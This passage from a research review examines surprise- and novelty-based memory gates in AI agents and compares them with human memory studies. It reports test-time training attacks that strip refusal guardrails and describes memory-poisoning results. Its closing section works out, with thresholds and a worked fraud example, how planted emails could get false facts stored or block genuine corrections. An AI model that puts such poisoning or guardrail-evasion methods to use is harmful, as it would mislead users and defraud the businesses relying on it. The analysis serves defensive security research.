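The weights $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, let the model leave irrelevant tokens out of the sum. The model now measures surprise over a passage rather than a single word. At a length of 10 million tokens, ATLAS did better than Titans on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters facts through very long documents.

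In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt Titans because Google had released no code and the original paper left several design choices open. Their version did not always beat standard models, mainly because it had to process text in short chunks. The memory did improve results, raising a ranking score in a film recommendation test from 0.34 to 0.44, just below the 0.45 of an established system.

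Di Nepi and colleagues also tested whether the memory could learn anything useful on its own by freezing the rest of the model and updating only the memory's weights on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly worsened after that. They suggest that the changing memory no longer matched the frozen parts that produce the keys and values. This is a reason to doubt that text can strongly alter such a model just by passing through its memory. However, they measured average performance on news text with a small model, and a memory could hold one planted fact without visibly changing that average.

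### Informative surprise and noise

An input can be hard to predict because it contains real news, such as a supplier's new account number, or because it is random, such as a tracking code at the bottom of an email. A raw error score doesn't distinguish between the two. *Worth Remembering* (Gorlo, Wise and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of leaves rustling in the wind. A robot that tries to predict every pixel will keep making large errors on the leaves, however often it has seen them.

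Bayesian surprise is one answer to this problem. Plain surprise, or surprisal, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the system gave to what it then observed. Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes the system's predictions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_x p_{\text{after}}(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}(x)}{p_{\text{before}}(x)}$$

For example, every roll of a fair thousand-sided die has a surprisal of about 10 bits. If the observer knows that the die is fair, no roll changes the prediction for the next one, so the Bayesian surprise is 0. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, the observer gives tails a probability of 25%, so a tail has a surprisal of only 2 bits. But the tail proves that the coin is fair and raises the predicted chance of another tail to 50%, which gives a Bayesian surprise of about 0.21 bits.

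Gorlo and colleagues built a robot memory on this idea. A video encoder called V-JEPA-2 turns the latest 64 camera frames into 1,024 numbers. Its training rewards features that help to predict hidden parts of a video, so it tends to discard random detail. The system tracks the recent mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each number and scores each new reading $z$ by its average distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

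$$s = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{d=1}^{1024} \frac{|z_d - \mu_d|}{\sigma_d}$$

When the score peaks above a threshold, the robot saves eight frames. The threshold is the median score plus roughly one standard deviation.

Gorlo and colleagues call this score Bayesian surprise, but they argue that under their simple statistical model the two kinds of surprise are equivalent apart from a constant. The protection against noise must therefore come from elsewhere. The encoder removes some noise, and dividing by $\sigma$ lowers the score of anything that has been fluctuating all along, such as the leaves. A sudden burst of noise that gets through the encoder would still score high.

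They tested the memory on questions about seven long recordings from a robot. Without saved episodes, the system answered 71.1% of the yes-or-no and descriptive questions correctly. Episodes saved at fixed intervals or at random raised this to 76.1%, and episodes chosen by surprise raised it to 79.6%, so more than half of the gain came from having any saved episodes. The evidence for surprise is stronger on questions about when something happened, where it reduced the average error from 1.79 to 1.51 minutes while the other two schedules increased it.

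The robot kept only 1.7% of the frames. But its baseline for "normal" covers only a short recent window, so a surprising subject that keeps coming back will trigger storage each time. In SAGE, by contrast, a stored copy makes the next copy less novel.

### AURA

Another way to separate useful surprises from noise is to train the gate on results, as *AURA* (Chen, 2026) does for robots. AURA's memory is a small grid of numbers that the robot reads at every step but rewrites only when a gate opens. The gate is a small network with three inputs: a summary of the current camera frame, the memory's last output and the memory's prediction error on the new frame. Chen trained the gate to help the robot choose the right action, with a penalty for writing too often.

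Chen describes the signal as surprise about actions. At run time, however, the surprise score is a squared error like the one in Titans, and actions affect the gate only through its training. AURA thus resembles D-MEM in combining surprise with usefulness, but it learns usefulness from the robot's task, while D-MEM uses a language model to judge it.

In a synthetic test, the system had to recall pairs of items from a long stream full of distractors. With the largest memory, AURA answered every question correctly and wrote about 2.2 times per second, compared with 20 for a version that wrote at every step. Gates that wrote about as often as AURA, but at random or regular intervals, scored about 37%, and a system without memory scored about 25%. The timing of writes clearly mattered, though the AURA result comes from only three training runs. Chen also trained a gate on a reconstruction task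 instead of on actions, but it mostly stopped writing, so the two kinds of training can't be compared fairly.

The robot test is much less informative. On long simulated manipulation tasks, the robot succeeded in 14 of 60 attempts with AURA, 14 of 60 without memory writes and 13 of 60 with a memory that wrote every time. AURA made 504 writes and the always-writing memory made 3,541. The gate did no visible harm, but the robot did just as well without memory writes, so the result can't show that the gate kept the right things.

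### A novelty detector with an AUROC of 0.966

In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) built two systems that use novelty in different ways and measured how well each detects it. The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen novel item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known item. An AUROC of 1 means that every novel item scores higher than every known one, and guessing would give 0.5.

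One of the systems, an image classifier, has a true surprise gate. A small network tries to reconstruct an image's embedding from a partly hidden view, and the system stores the image only if the error is high. This gate had an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0, depending on how many image classes the system already knew.

The figure of 0.966 comes from the other system, which adds a memory to a model that can discuss images. Its detector uses embedding similarity, not prediction error. Mouchon repeatedly drew 15 concepts the system had been taught and 15 it had not, which makes 225 pairs of one known and one novel concept. An AUROC of 0.966 means the detector ranked about 217 of those pairs correctly on average. The model's own stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.618.

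When this system detects something new, it asks the user for an explanation, stores the answer, and later gives it priority over what the model learned in training. Mouchon tested this with three corrections, including a new figure for the height of Mont Blanc, and the system used the corrected fact each time. The AUROC measures only how well the detector can tell new from known. Like the text gates, the system does not check whether an explanation is true.

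### How long the stored material lasts

The "persistent memory" in Titans consists of weights that stay fixed after training and store nothing from the user's text. The part that learns while reading is normally temporary. Behrouz and colleagues explain in *ATLAS* that what it learns typically doesn't carry over to a new context once the system clears the memory. Planted content can therefore last in Titans-style memory only if the system saves the memory's weights and loads them again. If the bookkeeper's agent ran on such a model without doing this, the false account number from March would be gone by the time the invoice arrived.

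Content can also fade within a session. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.01, 37% of a change would remain after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. But the model can set $\alpha$ close to 0, and Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans handles contexts of more than 2 million tokens. An agent that runs for weeks without clearing its context could therefore keep planted content for a long time without saving anything to a database.

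Chen designed AURA for a robot that runs in one endless episode without resets, so content stays in its memory until new writes or forgetting remove it. A run of 100,000 steps confirmed that the memory stays the same size, but it does not show how long the memory retains a particular item. Retention is easier to assess in the robot memory of Gorlo and colleagues because it saves ordinary images, which last until someone deletes them.

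In Mouchon's retention test, the system learned fifty facts, copied them from a short-term store to a long-term one, emptied the short-term store and cleared the conversation. It then recalled 99.2% of the facts. Mouchon argues that a network that keeps learning will forget whatever it stops rewriting, while an entry stored separately stays unchanged. By that argument, planted content would last longest in a store of separate entries, the kind most agents already use.

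### The security of weight updates during use

Direct evidence that updating a model's weights during use can be dangerous comes from a different kind of system. In test-time training, a model trains for a few steps on material related to a request, answers the request and then returns to its original weights. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested whether these steps make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

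They used 50 harmful requests and three kinds of update. In the first and mildest, the model trained only on the text of the request. In the second, it trained on five other harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a compliant answer. In the third, it trained on the opening words of a compliant answer to the request itself. They sampled ten answers per request and counted the attack as successful if at least one was harmful. The table gives each model's highest success rate across runs of 1, 2, 5 and 10 training steps.

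| Model | No update | Request only | Five examples | Start of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 18% | 96% | 80% |
| Llama3 8B | 2% | 24% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
| Llama3 70B | 4% | 8% | 94% | 92% |

The evidence for the two attacks with chosen training material is very strong. They also worked through a commercial training service, where the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model reached 100% with the five examples, for less than $2. The evidence for the mildest update is weaker. Each request accounts for two percentage points, and Gemma reached 18% after a single step but fell back to between 6% and 8% with longer training, while the larger models barely changed.

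Training can also make a model produce gibberish that begins like a compliant answer. In one check, an automatic judge marked all 50 such outputs as harmful, so Antonelli and colleagues added a test for meaningful content and counted only answers that passed it.

Antonelli and colleagues also propose a defence in which the provider keeps a secret set of harmful questions and answers, and checks whether an update makes those answers more likely. In tests on four models, this check caught every harmful update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. They expect that an attacker who knew or guessed the secret set could probably evade the check.

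This setting differs from a surprise gate in several ways. The attackers chose the training material and could submit it directly, whereas someone who emails an agent controls only some of the text it reads. The updates changed the model that writes the answers, while Titans changes a separate memory network. What the model learned did not depend on a surprise score, and the weights returned to their original values after each answer, so no change lasted. The mildest update is the closest to a memory that learns from incoming text, and it had the smallest effect. But Antonelli and colleagues tested it only on plain requests, so an attacker who tailored the text to the update might do better.

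*Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) shows that one person's input can also affect another's results. The attack targeted image classifiers that adapt to a shared stream of pictures from many users. The attacker had a copy of the original model but could not see other users' pictures and did not know how the service updated its weights. The attacker submitted slightly altered images that made the classifier give a chosen wrong label to about 90% of the pictures with a particular visual pattern, while its predictions for other pictures stayed close to normal. The attack works when the attacker's and victim's images are in the same batch, so the paper doesn't show that the effect would last until a later session.

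## What makes people remember, and what makes them misremember

Designers of novelty gates often appeal to human memory. Behrouz and colleagues justify the momentum in Titans by pointing to how a surprising event holds a person's attention, and D-MEM takes its name from dopamine. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on agent memory increasingly draws on neuroscience. People do often remember surprising things well, but the effect is smaller and less dependable than these designs suggest. False memories often arise because people have lost track of where the information came from.

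### The isolation effect

In 1933 the German psychologist Hedwig von Restorff described how people remember the odd item in a list better than the rest, which is now called the isolation effect or von Restorff effect. *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory* (Quent, Henson and Greve, 2021) describes one of her experiments. People studied four pairs of syllables along with one-off pairs of other kinds, such as numbers or patches of colour, and they recalled the one-off pairs better.

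Novelty may not be why people remember odd items better, though the effect looks like a novelty gate in the brain. *Electrophysiological analysis of the role of novelty in the von Restorff effect* cites a finding that people also remember an odd item better when it comes first in the list, before there is anything for it to differ from. The paper also reports brain recordings of people studying words, some of them in an unusual font. One part of the brain's response was larger for words that people later recalled, but this was equally true of ordinary and unusual words. Other experiments linked a larger response to better recall of the odd words, but only under certain conditions, such as when colour made the words stand out.

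Another explanation is that the odd item is easier to find later because few other memories resemble it. If so, at least part of the effect arises at recall, and a rule for what an agent writes to memory acts at the wrong stage to imitate it.

### The hippocampus and dopamine

In 2005, John Lisman and Anthony Grace proposed the best-known biological model of novelty and memory, a loop between the hippocampus and the midbrain. The hippocampus, which is essential for remembering events, compares incoming information with its predictions. If the two differ, it sends a signal through several other regions to midbrain cells that release dopamine. These cells connect back to the hippocampus. *Striatal and midbrain connectivity with the hippocampus selectively boosts memory* explains that the dopamine they release there enhances the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, which helps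 form the new memory.

*Locus Coeruleus and Dopamine-Dependent Memory Consolidation* calls the first stabilisation of a memory the "gate" to long-term storage. It also describes a "halo" around unexpected events, within which people keep even trivial memories from shortly before and after the event. In animal experiments, drugs that block certain dopamine receptors interfere with the benefit of novelty, which supports a role for dopamine.

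The evidence that a new experience helps people remember unrelated things from around the same time is mixed. In *Memory in Elementary School Children Is Improved by an Unrelated Novel Experience*, children heard a story and had a music lesson an hour later. If the lesson was new to them, they later answered more of the hard questions about the story correctly. A lesson made familiar by two weeks of repetition didn't help, and neither kind of lesson made a difference on easier questions. But *Novelty Before or After Word Learning Does Not Affect Subsequent Memory Performance* found no benefit in an experiment with 182 people.

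The biology also doesn't match D-MEM's formula very well. Dopamine cells in the midbrain respond to novelty whether or not there is a reward, while D-MEM gives a novel but useless message a score of 0. The Lisman and Grace model is therefore not evidence for this scoring rule, though the rule may be a sensible engineering choice.

### Prediction error and later recall

*Does prediction error drive one-shot declarative learning?* (Greve, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people remember a single pairing better when it breaks a prediction. In the first experiment, 20 people learned that some kinds of scene went with positive words and others with negative words. They then saw new scenes of the same kinds, each with a new word that fit or broke the pattern. In the memory test, they chose between three words that were all positive or all negative, so knowing the pattern couldn't help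 them.

In three further experiments, people saw a scene either several times with the same face, which set up a strong prediction, or only once with a face, which set up a weak one. The scene then appeared with a new face. The table shows how much better people remembered the new pairing when the prediction error was larger. The effect size $d$ is the difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

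| Experiment | People | Comparison | Advantage in percentage points | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Pattern broken or kept | 6 | 0.57 |
| 2a | 24 | Firm or weak prediction broken | 2 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| 2b | 24 | Firm or weak prediction broken | 3 (just short of significance) | 0.41 |
| 2c | 36 | Firm or weak prediction broken | 3 | 0.22 |

The results are all in the same direction, and people who slowed down more when the expected face did not appear also tended to remember more of the new pairings. But the advantage is modest, at 2 to 6 points.

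A related result has held up less well. In *Signed reward prediction errors drive declarative learning* (2018), De Loof, Ergo and colleagues had people guess the Swahili translations of Dutch words. People remembered a translation better the more the outcome exceeded their expectations. In *Does signed prediction error drive declarative memory?* (2026), Gurunandan, Greve and colleagues got a similar pattern with English words but found another explanation for it.

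In this task, people see four Swahili words and may then choose from one, two or all four of them. Many people already have a favourite, and with four options they can always pick it. The experimenters count a fixed share of guesses as correct, whatever the person chose. Someone who later forgets the answer and falls back on the favourite will therefore be right most often in the trials where an unlikely guess turned out to be correct, which are also the trials with the largest positive prediction error. Gurunandan and colleagues then let 60 people choose any of the four words and rate their confidence, and this time found no evidence that prediction error helped memory.

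In *Memory in humans and deep language models*, Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022) suggested that a language model could use surprisal to decide what to store. Fifty people listened to a 965-word story and then guessed words in it from the words just before them, while another 50 guessed without having heard it. Hearing the story helped more with words that GPT-2, an early language model, gave a low probability (high surprisal). But surprisal accounted for only 17% of the variation between words, and for 11% with the largest version of GPT-2. Part of this link may come from how the researchers measured memory, because people can often guess a predictable word without having heard the story, so hearing it can't improve their guesses much.

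### Surprise and novelty are different

Reviews of research on novelty and memory, such as *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* (Reichardt, Polner and Simor, 2020), report inconsistent results. Quent and colleagues think some of the confusion comes from treating surprise and novelty as the same thing. Commuters who meet a flock of sheep on a city road are surprised because they strongly expect cars and houses there. Someone who meets an unknown animal in an unknown place has no such expectation. Quent and colleagues' theory predicts that this person will learn very little, even though everything is new. In line with this, people remember made-up words and unknown melodies less well than real words and familiar tunes.

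This is a problem for the analogy with novelty gates. SAGE gives the false account number a low novelty score if the genuine one is already in the store. By Quent and colleagues' account, a person who knew the genuine number well would be surprised by the change and more likely to remember it. Gates that measure a text's distance from stored entries detect novelty, but they can miss surprise, which is what the best human evidence is about.

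### Memory for what fits

People also remember something well when it fits what they already know. Marlieke van Kesteren and colleagues showed people objects paired with scenes. Some pairs fitted, such as chalk with a classroom, some were neutral, such as a pen with a taxi rank, and some clashed, such as a soup ladle with a tennis court. Memory was best for the objects that fitted their scenes and worst for those that clashed.

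Van Kesteren and colleagues have a theory that allows for both effects. They propose that one brain system quickly absorbs information that fits a schema (organised prior knowledge), and another stores events that violate it. Memory should then be worst for events between these extremes, so that a graph of memory against fit is U-shaped. *Knowledge Is Power* tested this with arbitrary rules that people could not use to work out the answers. People remembered neutral events less well than events that followed or broke the rules.

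The shape depends on how memory is tested, however. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby, Greve and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 138 students, who saw scenes containing either an expected object, such as a tennis ball on a tennis court, or a surprising one, such as a bear. The students were better at recognising objects they had rated as expected. When they had to say whether an object had seemed expected or surprising, they did best with the highly expected and the highly surprising ones. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that seeing the ball again reminds people of a tennis court, which leads them back to the original scene, whereas seeing the bear does not.

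So the human evidence doesn't support a rule that simply prefers unfamiliar information. SAGE's results are consistent with this, since its answers became much worse when a high fixed threshold kept out all but the most novel facts.

### What surprise does to the rest of an event

The momentum in Titans rests on the idea that people remember the whole episode around a surprise. Ben-Yakov, Smith and Henson (2021) tested this idea in *The limited reach of surprise* by showing 340 people short films of everyday actions. Each film had two versions, identical except for one action. For example, an actor brushed their teeth with a toothbrush in one version and a stick of rhubarb in the other.

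The memory score was the share of real actions that people recognised minus the share of invented actions that they accepted. When people were tested immediately, the score was 0.75 for surprising actions and 0.51 for ordinary ones. In a separate group tested a day later, the scores were 0.71 and 0.39. The effect is much larger than the one Greve and colleagues found with word and face pairings, perhaps because actions like brushing teeth with rhubarb contradict expectations built up over a lifetime.

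Surprise made no difference to memory for earlier actions, even in the same scene. Memory for later actions in the scene seemed to get worse, falling from 0.40 to 0.33 in the group tested after a day, but this result weakened when Ben-Yakov and colleagues allowed for differences between individual actions. Surprise may therefore strengthen memory for one part of an event and weaken memory for the part that follows. Momentum might still be useful in Titans for technical reasons, but this experiment does not support the psychological argument for it.

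### Misinformation and mistaken sources

False content can enter a person's memory without being surprising. In a 1978 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident in which a car stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. They then asked a question about something else that mentioned a sign in passing. When the question named the right sign, 75% of people later picked the slide they had actually seen, compared with 41% when it named the wrong one. The false detail was ordinary and wasn't the focus of the question, so people had little reason to examine it.

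Psychologists disagreed about what had happened to the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the misleading question might not have changed it. They asked people to choose between the true detail and one that nobody had mentioned, and misled people did about as well as people who had not been misled. Some of the errors in the earlier test could have come from people who had never noticed the original detail, or who remembered both details and trusted the one in the question.

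Source monitoring is how people work out where a memory came from, such as whether they saw something or only read about it. In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed people a picture followed by a misleading description of it. People often said they had seen details that were only in the description. When Lindsay and Johnson asked them to identify the source of each detail, the errors largely disappeared. People still had the information about the source, but they hadn't used it until they were asked to.

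### The sleeper effect

A sleeper effect occurs when a message becomes more persuasive over time even though people had a reason to doubt it, such as an untrustworthy source. Carl Hovland and colleagues first reported it during research on US Army propaganda films in the Second World War. The films had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days.

Hovland's group first thought that people forget the source sooner than the message. But in later experiments many people could still name the source when asked. The group therefore proposed that the link between the message and its source weakens in memory, so that people recall the claim without the reason to doubt it. In the supplier story, suppose the bookkeeper notices that the address on the fraudster's email looks odd. Weeks later the bookkeeper might remember that the supplier changed banks but not think of the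 address.

The sleeper effect is hard to produce. In its weaker, *relative* form, a message from a trusted source loses influence over time while a message from a distrusted source loses less or none. In the *absolute* form, the message from the distrusted source gains influence. An earlier series of seven tests with 656 people found only the relative form.

*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 17 experiments with 29 separate tests, most of which found no significant absolute sleeper effect. Effect sizes ranged from −0.19 to 0.31, and the largest fell to 0.04 in a near-exact replication. The effect was more reliable when people picked out the message's main arguments, received a warning that gave them reason to doubt the message after reading it, and then immediately rated how much they trusted the source. In one test with a six-week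 delay, the effect size was 0.30 when the warning came after the message and −0.08 when it came before. Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the message and the warning have opposite effects, and that the warning's effect fades faster.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, supports some of these conditions. Distrusted messages gained more influence over time when both the arguments and the warning had a strong effect at first. The gain was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the warning came after it. The sleeper effect therefore does occur, but a distrusted source is not enough to produce it.

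*The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests why the order matters. If people learn about a source's credibility early, it shapes how they understand the message. If they learn about it later, they store it separately, and its link to the message weakens with time.

### Novelty and false news

The best-known evidence that false content benefits from novelty concerns sharing, not memory. In *The Spread of True and False News Online*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 fact-checked stories on Twitter. People were 70% more likely to share a false story than a true one. The false stories also differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

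This is consistent with the worry that a novelty gate favours false claims. But Vosoughi and colleagues couldn't show that novelty caused the sharing, and the stories fact-checkers choose may not be typical of news. People can also share a story and soon forget it. And a forged bank detail differs from a sensational rumour because it works best when it looks routine.

### The checks people have

People guard against misinformation from others using abilities that Dan Sperber and colleagues named *epistemic vigilance* in 2010. They check whether the source is competent and honest, and whether the content fits with what they already believe. The bookkeeper might notice the odd address, or wonder why a supplier of 20 years would change banks, and call to ask.

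These checks have a moderate effect at best. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which source credibility changed attitudes by 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations immediately after the message. For health claims on social media, *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* estimates the effect of an expert source at only 0.20, with large differences between studies.

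A novelty gate doesn't check the source. It compares new content with old, as a vigilant person would, but it measures similarity instead of checking for contradictions. It therefore favours claims that should make a person suspicious because they are so unlike everything that person knows.

### How far the analogy holds

Agents, like people, have limited capacity and so need to select what they remember, although the limit applies at a different stage. A database can hold far more text than an agent will ever need, but the context window limits how much the agent can use at once, and a crowded database makes the right entry harder to find.

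The separation of content from source carries over best from people to agents. In people it tends to happen gradually, but a memory writer can do it in one step by rewording an email's claim as a plain fact. An agent that saved only the claim cannot recall the odd address later, as the bookkeeper might if asked. But an agent can store the source in the same entry as the claim, where the link will not weaken with time. Research on the sleeper effect suggests a reason to do this, because a later search could return a claim without its warning if the system stores the two separately.

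Recalling a human memory also opens a period in which the brain can strengthen, weaken or update it, according to Liang and colleagues. An agent's memory entry stays the same however often the agent reads it, unless the system rewrites it. This matters for the fraudster because few people could recall a new account number six weeks after reading it once, while an agent can return every digit.

Surprise makes a person only somewhat more likely to remember something, and the memory usually fades. A gate with a threshold is all-or-nothing. In the worked example for SAGE, a candidate with a novelty of 0.124 goes to a model for merging, while one with 0.126 goes straight into the store. A small difference in novelty can therefore determine whether an agent keeps something for months, and the write uses almost no resources.

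An attacker who can run a copy of a memory system can also test 50 versions of a story in private and compare their novelty scores. A fraudster who tried that many on the same bookkeeper would soon arouse suspicion. This possibility follows from the published formulas, but nobody has measured how well it would work against a real agent, and the scores depend on the contents of a memory store that the attacker usually can't see.

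The last difference favours the defender. An agent's operator can read the memory store, compare an entry with the email it came from and delete the entry if it is false, provided the system recorded the source and has not already copied the claim into other entries. Nobody can delete a false belief from a person's memory, and people often continue to rely on information after learning that it was wrong.

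## How an adversary could use a novelty gate

No published experiment has tested an attack on a gate that favours new text. The closest is *MemPoison*, which tested the opposite rule, a filter that rejects entries unlike the rest of the store. Across 1,227 cases and ten models, planted memories changed the agent's answer in 62.6% of cases without a defence and in 43.4% with the filter. Some of the planted entries must have been unusual for the filter to work, and a gate that favours novelty would presumably have let those in. But when the attack was a single planted record, the rate fell only from 45.4% to 41.1%, so most of the successful single records did not stand out from the store.

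The published formulas for SAGE, D-MEM and A-MAC imply five weaknesses, but nobody has tested these inferences. To exploit any of them, an attacker needs a way to get the agent to read their text, such as an email or a web page, but doesn't need access to the model's weights or the memory store.

### Claims on subjects the store doesn't cover

A novelty gate scores a piece of text against the store, and the outsider writes the text. A claim on a subject that the store doesn't cover has no close neighbours, so the gate treats it as new whether or not it is true. In SAGE the result depends on the density score, which is close to the similarity of the nearest entry when kappa is large. The routing rule gives these limits:

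| Threshold | Stores directly | Sends to a model for merging | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.275 (density of 0) | Density score up to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.45 | Above 0.45 |
| 0.10 | Up to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.025 (the floor) | Up to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |

An attacker's false claim gets into memory if it is about as new as an ordinary fact. When Wang and colleagues calibrated the simpler version of their gate, 80% of the candidate facts in LoCoMo had a density score of 0.572 or less. That is a novelty of at least 0.21, well above the 0.125 that SAGE requires at a threshold of 0.10.

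It is harder to find a subject that the memory store lacks now but the user will need later, such as a supplier the firm has just taken on. The fraudster can do this without seeing the store by guessing well what the agent hasn't read yet.

A novelty gate can't make agents much more likely to store planted content, though. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a text in the result of one tool call and followed the agent through later tasks. Four of the five memory systems they tested stored some form of the text in 98–99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, possibly because the model that extracts facts left the planted part out. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents that already held memories of a five-day working week stored planted content 98% of the time on average. If most systems save nearly everything an attacker sends, a novelty gate is more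 likely to do harm by keeping out sound entries.

### The advantage of the first entry

Suppose the fraudster's email reaches the agent before the new supplier's first genuine invoice, and the false account number enters the store. When the genuine number arrives, its similarity to the false entry is, say, 0.95, and its similarities to the two other entries in the store are 0.1 and 0. With a kappa of 10, the genuine number's density score is 0.84 and its novelty is 0.08. At a threshold of 0.10, SAGE drops it as a duplicate. The false number stays, and SAGE has no delete operation to remove it later.

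How often SAGE would drop a correction depends on the threshold. Even with the threshold at its floor, two sentences that differ by a few digits could easily be similar enough for SAGE to drop the second. A correction that explains the mistake in different words would probably be less similar, so SAGE would store it or send it to a model that may correct the number. The merging step can also help the attacker, because the model might overwrite a genuine entry when it receives a false claim to merge.

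D-MEM would still admit the correction to its short-term buffer if its model rated it as useful. A utility of 0.75 is enough, even with a surprise of 0.

In A-MAC the first entry has a different advantage, because it gets points for novelty that a correction cannot. In the earlier example, a false account number on a new subject scored 0.80. The correction gets the same score on every factor except novelty, where it gets 0.05 instead of 0.6, so its total is 0.69. A-MAC admits the correction, but under the conflict rule the paper describes, it keeps the false entry because that entry has the higher score. If A-MAC recalculates old scores, then after a month it keeps the correction instead.

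To exploit a novelty gate, an attacker has to get false information to the agent before the agent stores the true information. That requires luck or some knowledge of the firm's affairs. A supplier of 20 years is a poor target because its account number is already in the store.

### Crowding out sound facts

An attacker might send many versions of a false claim so that true facts on the same subject look redundant. In SAGE, this has two opposing effects. The extra neighbours raise a true fact's density score, which lowers its novelty. But if the extra entries take up no new volume, they also make the store denser, which lowers the novelty threshold the fact must meet.

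An adversary can lower a sound fact's novelty only so far by planting similar claims, because the density score can't exceed the similarity to the closest entry. If the fact has a similarity of 0.85 to the planted claims, no number of copies can push its novelty below (1 − 0.85)/2 = 0.075.

An artificial example shows which effect is larger. A store holds 100 entries whose 384-number embeddings are at right angles to one another. An adversary adds one entry, also at right angles to the rest, with a similarity of 0.85 to a sound fact that has not arrived yet. Kappa is then about 39, and the sound fact has a novelty of 0.13. With 100 identical copies of the planted entry, kappa rises to about 258 and the fact's novelty falls to 0.08. If the threshold stayed at 0.10, SAGE would store the fact in the first case and drop it in the second.

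But if the volume is unchanged, the extra entries almost double the density, which lowers the target threshold from 0.10 to about 0.048. SAGE eventually stores the sound fact after all. If all the copies arrived at once, smoothing would delay the drop in the threshold, so SAGE would need about six more write steps before it sent the fact for merging and more than 25 before it stored it directly.

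SAGE would also prevent this cluster of planted entries from forming. After the first planted entry, an identical copy has a novelty of 0.06, below the threshold of 0.10. The attacker would need reworded versions with dissimilar embeddings, so fewer of them would be close to the sound fact.

In practice the threshold may rarely be as high as 0.10. SAGE calculates the volume by multiplying the ranges of the stored embeddings along 16 main directions, so the volume can be tiny when the ranges are below 1. If each range is 0.8, the volume is 0.028, and a store of only 20 entries has a density of about 710, which puts the target at the floor. Wang and colleagues don't report the ranges, so this is a guess about real stores. If it is right, SAGE will usually drop only near-duplicates. With a large kappa, one planted entry is enough to block a near-duplicate, so crowding adds little to the advantage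 of coming first. Crowding also takes many messages, which makes the attack easier to notice.

### Usefulness scores that the text can raise

D-MEM and A-MAC require more than novelty, but they judge most of their other criteria from the same text. In D-MEM, a message with a surprise of 0.5 and a utility of 0.3 scores 0.27, so the system skips it. If different wording led the model to rate its utility at 0.8, the score would be 0.72. D-MEM would then store the message and have a model revise older notes to fit it, which could corrupt notes that had been sound.

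A-MAC's five factors offer less protection than expected. With equal weights, a new message that the extractor copies word for word gets 0.40 of the required 0.55 from recency and confidence alone. Its scores for utility, novelty and type then need to total only 0.75 out of a possible 3. The attacker can also write the message to look like a type that the rules favour. The fitted weights would change these figures, but not which factors the attacker can influence.

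Attacks on agents without novelty gates suggest that looking useful matters more than looking new. *ZoneClaw* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and keep notes in their workspace. According to the paper, the central challenge in designing its attacks is making content seem useful enough for the agent to keep. Each test message combines harmless, useful details with a false claim. In one scenario, a seller's listing describes warehouses, contracts and installation, but falsely names the attacker's shop as the current place to buy the product.

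The fraudster's email works the same way, by including ordinary news about prices. A gate that rates a whole message, as D-MEM's does, may let the false part in because the rest is useful. SAGE avoids this problem by scoring each extracted fact separately, but its only check on usefulness is then the extractor.

Nobody has measured how far wording can raise the ratings in D-MEM or A-MAC. An attacker with access to the same language model could test wordings in advance, but an attacker without that access would have to guess.

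### The empty store

SAGE stores every candidate when it has nothing to compare it with. D-MEM's rule for the opening messages is safer because text planted early can't trigger a revision of other notes. That text must also still meet D-MEM's minimum utility, which appears to be 0.3 in Song and Xin's plots. An attacker can exploit an empty store only soon after someone installs the agent or clears its memory.

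Experiments do show that attacks work better on an empty store, but mostly because of what happens at recall. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested a health-records agent that several users share. The attacker, an ordinary user, tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the store already held six ordinary entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates were 6.7% and 0%. Sunil and colleagues think the agent recalled the ordinary entries and followed their pattern. They tested only one pair of patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

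Larger tests also showed that existing memories reduce recall of planted text but have little or no effect on its storage. Yang and colleagues gave agents a history of about 50 ordinary conversations before planting anything. In Letta, this reduced recall of the planted text from 55.7% of later tasks to 7.9%. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of harmless memories from 100 to 3,000, recall fell in one setting from 99% to 77%. With 3,000 memories, the whole attack still succeeded in 59–69% of cases.

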